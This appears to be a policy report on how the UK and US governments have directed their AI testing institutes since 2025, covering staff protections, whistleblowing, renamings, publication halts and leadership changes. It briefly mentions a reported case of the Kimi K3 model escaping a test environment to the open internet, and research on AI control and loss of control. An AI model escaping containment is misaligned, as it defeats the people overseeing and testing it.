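Established career employees have much more protection. To remove one, an agency must normally give notice and a reason, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. The administration has argued that Article II of the Constitution lets the president bypass this system and fire career staff directly. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman wrote that accepting the argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

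OPM has also issued a rule that lets it declare serving employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals in place of the tribunal. AFGE and three other unions sued over the rule in August 2026.

### Schedule Policy/Career

The largest formal change for policy staff is Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career jobs from which agencies can dismiss people without the usual procedure. It covers positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Trump created it as "Schedule F" in October 2020, Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it under the new name on his first day back in office. About 94% of comments on OPM's proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took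 effect on 9 March.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), people in these jobs lose the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and are no longer covered by the statutory procedure for dismissing poor performers. They also fall outside the law under which the Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog, investigates retaliation and other prohibited personnel practices. Agencies must still hire them on merit.

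Trump moved the first jobs into the class on 3 June 2026 with an order published in the Federal Register, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). The order affected about 8,000 employees, fewer than the 50,000 OPM had first estimated. FedAgent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that about 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale.

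The order lists four NIST position descriptions, all for policy advisers. It includes no NIST scientists and does not show whether any of the advisers work at CAISI. Several employees can share one position description, so more than four people may have moved.

CAISI's testers therefore seem to have kept the ordinary protections. An administration official said at the time that it had no plans to add more job titles, FedAgent reported. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has interpreted the class broadly enough to include people who work with unpublished policy proposals. A researcher who comments on draft AI guidance might fit that description.

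Several lawsuits challenge the new class. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and an association of federal employees and retirees argue that it violates the Civil Service Reform Act and employees' right to due process. In August 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss their case, and they filed their opposition in October. The court had not ruled by late October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs in a separate Maryland case had not won any relief either, according to the Clearinghouse's entry for *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*.

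### The argument over control of policy staff

The administration bases its case on the president's election. According to Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), executive branch officials must answer to the president because they use power that the president delegates to them. OPM's original proposal, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), accepted that most employees do their jobs faithfully, but argued that some use their positions to advance their own political preferences and that this undermines democracy.

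The June 2026 order added survey evidence that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a serious underperformer. These figures are good evidence that managers find dismissal difficult, but they don't measure how often career staff obstruct elected leaders. The democratic argument is also stronger for someone who drafts AI policy than for someone who counts how many test networks a model broke into.

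Opponents expect political firings and self-censorship. Everett Kelley, AFGE's president, said workers who once felt comfortable reporting waste and mismanagement would now be "afraid for their jobs if they speak out" (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). OPM replies that its rule explicitly prohibits patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination. In the Government Accountability Project's case, the plaintiffs asked the court to let seven affected members give evidence under pseudonyms. The request suggests the fear is real, though it does not show that anyone has suffered retaliation.

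OPM did not help its case when it asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. According to AFGE, a federal judge ruled on 11 September 2026 that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it nationwide, and OPM replaced it.

### Whistleblowing and disagreement over policy

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 prohibits retaliation against federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious waste or mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can go to the press unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. In those cases, they can go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. A 2012 amendment also protects disclosures about the censorship of research,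 if the employee reasonably believes the censorship is causing or will cause one of these harms or abuses.

The Act protects disagreement with a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals such wrongdoing or danger. If managers hid a test showing that a widely used AI model would help criminals shut down hospitals, a CAISI researcher who reported this to the inspector general would have a strong claim to protection, but one who told a newspaper that the White House had rejected mandatory testing would have a much weaker claim. Courts consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would occur, so a general warning about human extinction might not count as disclosing a "specific" danger.

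Employees may also give information to either chamber of Congress, a committee or an individual member, and the Lloyd-LaFollette Act bars interference with that right.

Policy staff in the new schedule have less protection because the statute excludes their type of position. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has said that the schedule preserves whistleblower protections, and OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* gives agencies a template for internal rules on prohibited personnel practices. Internal rules are a weak substitute for an outside investigator when the complaint is about the agency's own leaders.

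### The same three statements under American rules

In the earlier example, a researcher's AI model took over 12 of 40 simulated company networks. If anyone can download the model, the result is probably fundamental research, in which case NIST is not allowed to reject the paper because the number embarrasses an administration that promotes AI. If a company supplied the model in confidence, the paper may lose that status, and the researcher may have to leave out some details. The First Amendment is unlikely to help in either case, because publishing results is part of the researcher's job. Changing the 12 to a 3 would be falsification under Commerce's integrity policy.

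The researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2040 is less clearly protected. Commerce treats forecasting as science, and its researchers may draw conclusions from work related to their jobs. But the estimate goes well beyond the results of a test on 40 networks. Without mentioning politics, a reviewer could object under the Gold Standard order that nobody can reproduce the estimate or prove it false in time to be useful. Forecasts have caused trouble at Commerce before, notably in the 2019 hurricane dispute.

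The researcher could instead publish the estimate in a private capacity with a disclaimer, and reviewers would have no ground in the 14-day review to object to the number itself. If the agency later punished the researcher, a court would ask whether producing such estimates was part of the job. A researcher whose job includes forecasting could therefore have less constitutional protection for the estimate than a colleague who only tests software.

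Only a designated spokesperson could call for a pause in AI development on the department's behalf. The researcher could still call for one in an article written in a private capacity, after the same review. Since a pause is clearly a matter of public concern, a court would focus on disruption to the agency's work. CAISI could argue that companies lend it their models voluntarily and might stop if its testers campaigned for a pause. This argument would be serious against someone who negotiates with the companies or advises on policy, but weaker against a junior engineer.

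### Comparison with Britain

The UK and US rules differ most over private opinions. A UK AISI researcher may not publicly oppose the government's AI policy even in their own time, and a department can refuse to clear an article for reasons outside any fixed list. At CAISI, reviewers can refuse on only a few grounds and have a short time to decide. British officials also give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers, while an American researcher has a legal right to take concerns to Congress. Both governments can still withhold confidential test results, so a CAISI researcher may be free to state an alarming opinion but not to publish the evidence for it.

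A US administration can appoint and remove the people above CAISI's researchers at will, as Collin Burns's four days as director showed, whereas UK AISI's directors are civil servants and harder to replace. A new leader can change which models the centre tests and how much of its work relies on confidential material. Those choices affect how many of its papers qualify as fundamental research, even if Commerce's rules on publication stay the same.

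## How the two governments redefined the institutes in 2025

In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, did so in February, and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, followed in June. Their statements are good evidence of what political leaders wanted people to hear about the institutes, but not of what staff then did.

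A government can change an institute's name, its remit, or the terms its staff and partners may use. A new name alone need not affect research, but a narrower remit can end a line of testing. Restricting the terms can make results harder to describe plainly, even if every test continues.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" in February | "AI Safety Institute" became "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in June |
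| Remit | Ministers excluded bias and kept misuse and loss of control | Lutnick kept cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added foreign influence and resistance to foreign regulation |
| Vocabulary | No published text banned a term | NIST reportedly dropped "AI safety" and other terms from an agreement with research partners, and the White House told it to remove others from its guidance |

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

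Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, the same week Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's main concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change", but later called the announcement a "reset". It also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, on using AI in public services.

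In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute would not work on bias because its staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", and so did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. In an interview for a video report by Brooksl, he said the new name reflected his wish "to be honest with the public" about the work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers that he had watched the institute do since taking office.

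The press release did not mention loss of control, and some readers concluded that the government had dropped it. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), written the night before the speech, said the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok". But in the speech, Kyle told the conference that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, "would be catastrophic".

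Kyle also said that the UK rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". A UK AISI researcher who wanted clearance for an alarming forecast could cite Kyle's remarks about catastrophe, but a cautious manager could cite this remark against it.

### Whether the work had always been the same

Kyle described the change to Parliament in two ways on 24 February. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the priorities that staff "have always focussed on", and that their work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, he wrote that the institute "will not focus on" such issues. The statement suggests that the remit had not changed, but the letter's wording could mean that it had.

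The institute's founding documents do not support the statement on bias. At the launch in November 2023, Sunak's government promised to explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers gave Parliament more detail in a policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

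- abilities that could help malicious people, such as those useful for cyber crime or weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
- the strength of safeguards and security
- loss of control

The paper also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. Safety and security were both "in scope".

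Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, gave MPs a similarly broad definition of safety a week after the launch. Greg Clark, then the science committee's chair, asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, and Clifford replied, "I think it is a safety risk" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Clifford was explaining what safety had meant at the summit, and thought the civil servant alongside him was better placed to discuss wider policy. His answer is therefore weaker evidence about the institute than the policy paper, though the two agree.

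In a 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would become a research director and lead its work on societal impacts. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on such topics.

Kyle's claim has some support elsewhere. Before the summit, the UK government said in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and that existing domestic and international processes could best address misinformation, bias and discrimination. After the renaming, the institute kept three of its four original areas and part of the fourth, since it still studies whether models can manipulate people. On its AI Security Institute web page, it still describes its subject as "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting this to security.

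The institute's work therefore did not "centre on" bias, but it was wrong to suggest that bias had never been a priority. The 2023 paper does not mention freedom of speech in any of its four areas, so Kyle seems to have ruled out work that the institute had not been assigned.

The speech also affected publication more directly. In 2023 ministers had promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world" as far as was safe. In Munich, Kyle said he had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. UK AISI has since published comparisons that include Chinese models, so this did not become a permanent ban.

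### The argument over bias

Ministers had a good case for narrowing the remit. Labour had won an election seven months earlier, and ministers normally decide what government bodies work on. A small institute also has to choose its priorities, and the UK government had argued in 2023 that only governments could test AI for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Universities and charities can test published models for bias, but cannot easily find out whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon. A narrower remit also makes it easier for companies and MPs to judge whether the institute is doing its job.

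Critics doubted that anyone else in government would do the work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quoted Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Dudfield said that if government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, it risked leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

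Kyle answered part of this criticism in his parliamentary statement. His department was already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. As Kyle described them, neither programme would test the most advanced models before release. UK AISI had access to such models, so the government gave up an opportunity to test them for bias, which its other teams may not have had.

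The argument that scientists should not act as politicians is weaker than the argument about limited staff, because some questions about bias can be answered by measurement. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes a study in which Genevieve Smith of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. ChatGPT's responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse on comprehension and 25% worse on demeaning content.

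The duty of impartiality would not have prevented UK AISI from producing similar findings. Ministers could still have decided whether the gap was unfair and whether companies should have to close it.

### The March 2025 wording instruction

The US AI Safety Institute's vocabulary changed before its name did. Its consortium of outside research partners included more than 280 organisations by June 2025, and members signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the original call for members, listed "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness" among the kinds of expertise they could contribute. It also stated that the project served the priorities of an executive order Joe Biden had signed that week, so the original vocabulary was also partly a product of political direction.

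In January 2025 Donald Trump issued his own order calling for AI systems to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement in early March. Smith, citing Wired, wrote that NIST had removed the three terms from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged members to work on discrimination by gender, race, age or economic status, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

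The two accounts differ on how far the instruction went. Biometric Update reported that NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. If Smith's version is right, NIST changed what it asked for but did not necessarily control how partners described their own research. In both versions, NIST addressed the instruction to outside partners, so it does not show that NIST forbade its own employees to say "AI safety". By April, however, the directive against "ideological bias" had also begun to reach government scientists, according to Whitford (2025) in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

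Smith argued that calling research on fairness "ideological" is itself taking a political position. A defender of the administration could reply that "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" were never neutral terms, and that a new president need not keep the previous president's language. This reply is less convincing for "AI safety", which was still part of the institute's name at the time and covers work on weapons and cyber attacks that the administration wanted to continue.

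### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick announced the new American name on 3 June. He kept the centre inside NIST and told it to go on making voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluating their models. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and does not mention loss of control.

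The phrase "demonstrable risks" favours risks that can be shown now over predicted ones, but the words "such as" leave the list of risks open. A manager could therefore use the wording either to turn down or to approve work on whether future systems will escape human control.

Lutnick also gave the centre the new job of looking for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in AI systems from adversary countries, and assessing how widely people were adopting those systems. Abroad, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure that the United States dominated international standards. In 2023, NIST had described the institute's international role as sharing best practices with allied countries and aligning their tests.

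CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation could affect what its researchers feel able to publish. If a CAISI test showed that a safeguard required by European law prevented a dangerous kind of misuse, the finding would be legitimate, but it would weaken the case against such rules that the centre might have to make abroad.

Lutnick's most combative claim was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example. The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so the charge makes more sense as an attack on the Biden administration's wider policies. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee about the change that month, in a slide that set out the centre's functions but did not repeat the accusation.

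Lutnick made a better case for the change at a gala on the evening of the announcement. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him as wanting "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". An institute that depends on companies for access has good reason to seem useful to them. The new name may also have helped the institute survive, since people in the industry had feared earlier in the year that the administration would close it.

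The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement on these grounds. Its spokesman saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School was less sure. Lutnick had promised both that security standards would not limit innovators and that AI systems would meet them, which Carvao called "somewhat contradictory" (*Safety secure innovation*, 2025). By July he saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, 2025).

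Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation, thought that the centre now gave industry too much influence and neglected universities and civil society. But she traced part of the problem to the Biden years. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she had asked that all of the consortium's planned working groups consider bias and discrimination. According to Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), NIST did not do this, and its proposed group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security". The American institute had therefore begun to move away from social harms before Trump returned to office.

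### The AI Action Plan

The White House gave NIST further instructions in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls its measures "recommended policy actions", but NIST is under the president's control and could hardly treat them as optional.

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying and managing AI risks. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so NIST had nothing to delete on that subject. The instruction could still lead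 NIST to avoid these subjects in future editions.

Trump defended the policy as a return to neutrality. On the day the plan came out, he also signed an order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy, and said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". There is a reasonable argument for this, since federal guidance can influence companies across the country, and voters who dislike DEI policies may object when a standards agency promotes them. But the order's examples of partisan bias were DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism" (Michigan Public, 2025), all targets of the American right. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize* said the instruction to NIST resembled top-down censorship, much the same charge that Lutnick had made against the previous administration.

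The plan also directed CAISI to study whether advanced Chinese models reflected the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Kyle had said that government scientists should not decide what counts as bias, but CAISI's scientists now had to do so for one country's models. The task has a legitimate purpose, since American companies use Chinese models and might pass state censorship on to their customers. Testers can measure this bias fairly, for example by putting the same questions to models from several countries. But if they test only Chinese models, each result could be accurate and the public would still learn nothing about political slant in American models.

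The plan gave CAISI a larger role in addressing technical risks than Lutnick's statement had. The centre was to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for cyber risks and for their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would also work with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, on AI control systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed both the evaluations and the research with DARPA.

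The work on control and interpretability overlaps with research on loss of control, although the plan justified it mainly by the need for predictable AI in defence. This overlap suggests that the administration restricted the language of AI safety more than the technical work. A CAISI researcher who wanted to study whether people could keep control of advanced AI had official support, but would have been wise to present the work as national security research. The language changed again in 2026, when the centre became CAISSI and NIST began to refer to "super intelligence systems".

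## Dismissals, publication orders and reporting lines since 2025

The Trump administration has intervened far more openly in the American institute than British ministers have in theirs. Between February 2025 and November 2026, it left the institute's staff out of an international summit, replaced a new director within days, halted publication of model assessments and put senior officials under White House direction. Only the halt to publication directly restricted what researchers could tell the public about AI risk. The other changes affected who led the researchers and who those leaders reported to. Officials gave little or no explanation for several of these decisions.

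### Paris and the threatened job cuts, February 2025

The US delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 included nobody from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI. The new administration does not appear to have explained why it left the institute out. Governments usually send people who will argue for their policies, so the omission suggests that the institute had little standing with the White House, but it is not evidence that anyone objected to the institute's findings.

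The following week, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target probationary staff, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered a request for comment. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. The Senate confirmed him as commerce secretary on the day of the reports.

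Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts would deprive the country of "the eyes and ears we need" to detect nuclear and biological risks from AI. But the threat to the institute, which survived, is weak evidence of hostility to research on those risks. The administration was choosing people by length of service, and the 497 jobs Axios counted included most of those in a programme to support semiconductor manufacturing. Cuts on that basis could have emptied the institute without anyone considering what its researchers had said.

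Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure about two weeks before the reports. Some observers suspected political pressure. In a public farewell, Kelly said no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year, to run the American National Standards Institute. Senior officials often leave when the presidency changes parties, so the timing alone does not show that anyone forced Kelly to leave.

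### Collin Burns, April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had worked for OpenAI and, since December 2024, for Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Within days, Commerce gave the job to Chris Fall.

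The department says it selected Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but did not say why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign from the job. By its account, the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarised the Post's report a week later. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, gave a similar account in an August letter to Lutnick, writing that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna cited the Post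 and another press report, so the letter adds little independent support.

The two versions conflict over whether Burns had started work and who made the decision. Their accounts of the motive are easier to reconcile, since Commerce could have changed its mind because the White House objected. Burns's time at Anthropic was listed on a public LinkedIn profile, which suggests that Commerce either knew about it and saw no problem or had not checked.

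An administration of either party might also have reasonably worried about a conflict of interest, because a director who had just left Anthropic would have overseen tests of its models. However, Commerce did not give this as its reason, and the Post's account suggests that the reason was the company's quarrel with the government.

Neither version attributes the decision to anything Burns had said about AI risk. If the Post was right, the White House objected to where Burns had worked. Such an objection could still affect what others say, because many people with the skills to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. A CAISI researcher with a similar background might hesitate to publish a result that favoured a company the president disliked.

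Fall was an experienced manager of government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Earlier, he had held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

### The deleted announcement, May 2026

On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

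By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The link first showed an error message and later led to the centre's general page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to questions, and Reuters could not establish why the announcement was gone.

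The deleted text described how the centre worked with companies and contained no results about any particular model. Someone may have removed it because the White House was arguing over who should do the testing. According to the national security law publication Lawfare, the administration spent several days in May considering whether to vet new models before release, then backed away from tighter regulation. Meanwhile, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a testing centre under the director of national intelligence, although Commerce already had one. An announcement that presented CAISI as the industry's main contact in government would have been awkward during that dispute. But an error or a problem with one of the companies could also explain the deletion.

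### The June executive order

Trump settled part of the dispute on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, which moved the government's main assessment of AI cyber abilities into a classified process. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. The process has roughly these steps:

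1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies measure the model's advanced cyber abilities against classified benchmarks and a threshold set by the NSA's director.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, should get the model early.

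Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out a compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly proposed a review of up to 90 days.

The order gives NIST a minor role and does not name CAISI. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA about the threshold, but need not consult NIST. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

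This arrangement can limit what researchers say even if no rule targets their speech. If CAISI staff help with a classified test, they cannot publish the result or lawfully give it to a newspaper. They could still discuss general trends in AI, but they might have to leave out their best evidence.

The order's classified process covers only cyber abilities, so tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades human control do not become secret under it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that the order continued a shift from AI safety towards security. Its report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also pointed out that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency about testing. CAISI had therefore been publishing its assessments by choice, which made the practice easier to stop.

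The agencies that took over were not obviously better prepared. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA has much more expertise in cyber security, but it is an intelligence agency that does most of its work in secret.

### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models for other agencies.

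The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. The newspaper reported that officials worried people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing.

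The reported pause was broader than the executive order, which classified assessments of cyber abilities, because officials told CAISI to hold back reports of its model reviews in general. They also seem to have kept the restriction after the original reason lapsed. The White House said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but in November ABC News carried the Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was never complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July.

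Rivalry inside the government may have mattered as much as secrecy. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If a competing office also controls when CAISI can publish, it can weaken CAISI without disputing any of its findings.

Even so, this is the clearest case of political direction over publication at either institute. Political appointees reportedly stopped the centre from publishing a category of findings, and its published output fell sharply. The reports do not show that the appointees had read a particular assessment and disliked its conclusion. They also do not describe a ban on staff expressing personal opinions about AI risk. Separate rules cover those opinions.

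### The argument over secrecy

National security is a serious reason to withhold some results. An assessment that describes how a model broke into a particular kind of system could help attackers do the same. A hostile government might use a score alone to judge which model is worth stealing. The danger is greater when the centre has tested a model without its usual safeguards, because the result may reveal abilities that ordinary users cannot access. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that the White House had defended secrecy about parts of the evaluation process.

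Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this case but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where it could. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June, he agreed with the effort to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the American industry. He said CAISI's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

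Budd also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and the director's authority may extend only to the threshold for covered models. On Budd's reading, a CAISI scientist would need the director's agreement to share a cyber result with outside colleagues.

Khanna was more critical in his letter of 13 August, complaining that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI Action Plan required it to study them. The plan required publication only "as appropriate", so the administration could say it had kept to the wording. But the argument that publication could help hackers is much less persuasive here, because a report that a Chinese chatbot repeats its government's position on Taiwan would not help anyone break into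 a computer system.

Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the reported block on assessments and the deletion of the May announcement, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also raised a report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, which is closer to a loss-of-control risk than to censorship.

Both lawmakers focused on Chinese models, which probably made their requests easier for the administration to accept, since a report on DeepSeek's weaknesses supports American policy. Publishing such a report tests scientific independence less than publishing a report that a leading American model is unsafe, which could hurt a company the government wants to succeed.

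### Chris Fall's resignation, July 2026

Fall left in July, three months after taking the job. On 20 July The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cited two sources saying he had resigned, and a Commerce spokesman confirmed this to Axios the same day. The department made Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, acting director of the centre as well.

Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Commerce did not explain the circumstances of Fall's departure. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But in its April statement to reporters, Commerce had called Fall "the next Director" and had not mentioned a time limit. The department said in July that it expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks, but it had not found a permanent one by early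 November.

Khanna wrote in the main text of his letter that Fall had resigned, but in his first question to Lutnick he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Both could be true, since officials can force a resignation. But only the resignation is confirmed, and Khanna offered no direct evidence that anyone had demanded it. MeriTalk described Fall as the second director to resign in three months, without saying that anyone had forced him out.

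Events during Fall's short tenure may have frustrated him, but they don't establish why he left. The centre lost control of its publications, and the White House gave other agencies the leading role in cyber testing. The White House also launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, and did not list CAISI among those involved, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

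### The dispute over the testing rules

The administration also kept the rules of the new process secret. In August, after the White House said it had finished the framework, the campaign group Protect Democracy requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also asked for the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

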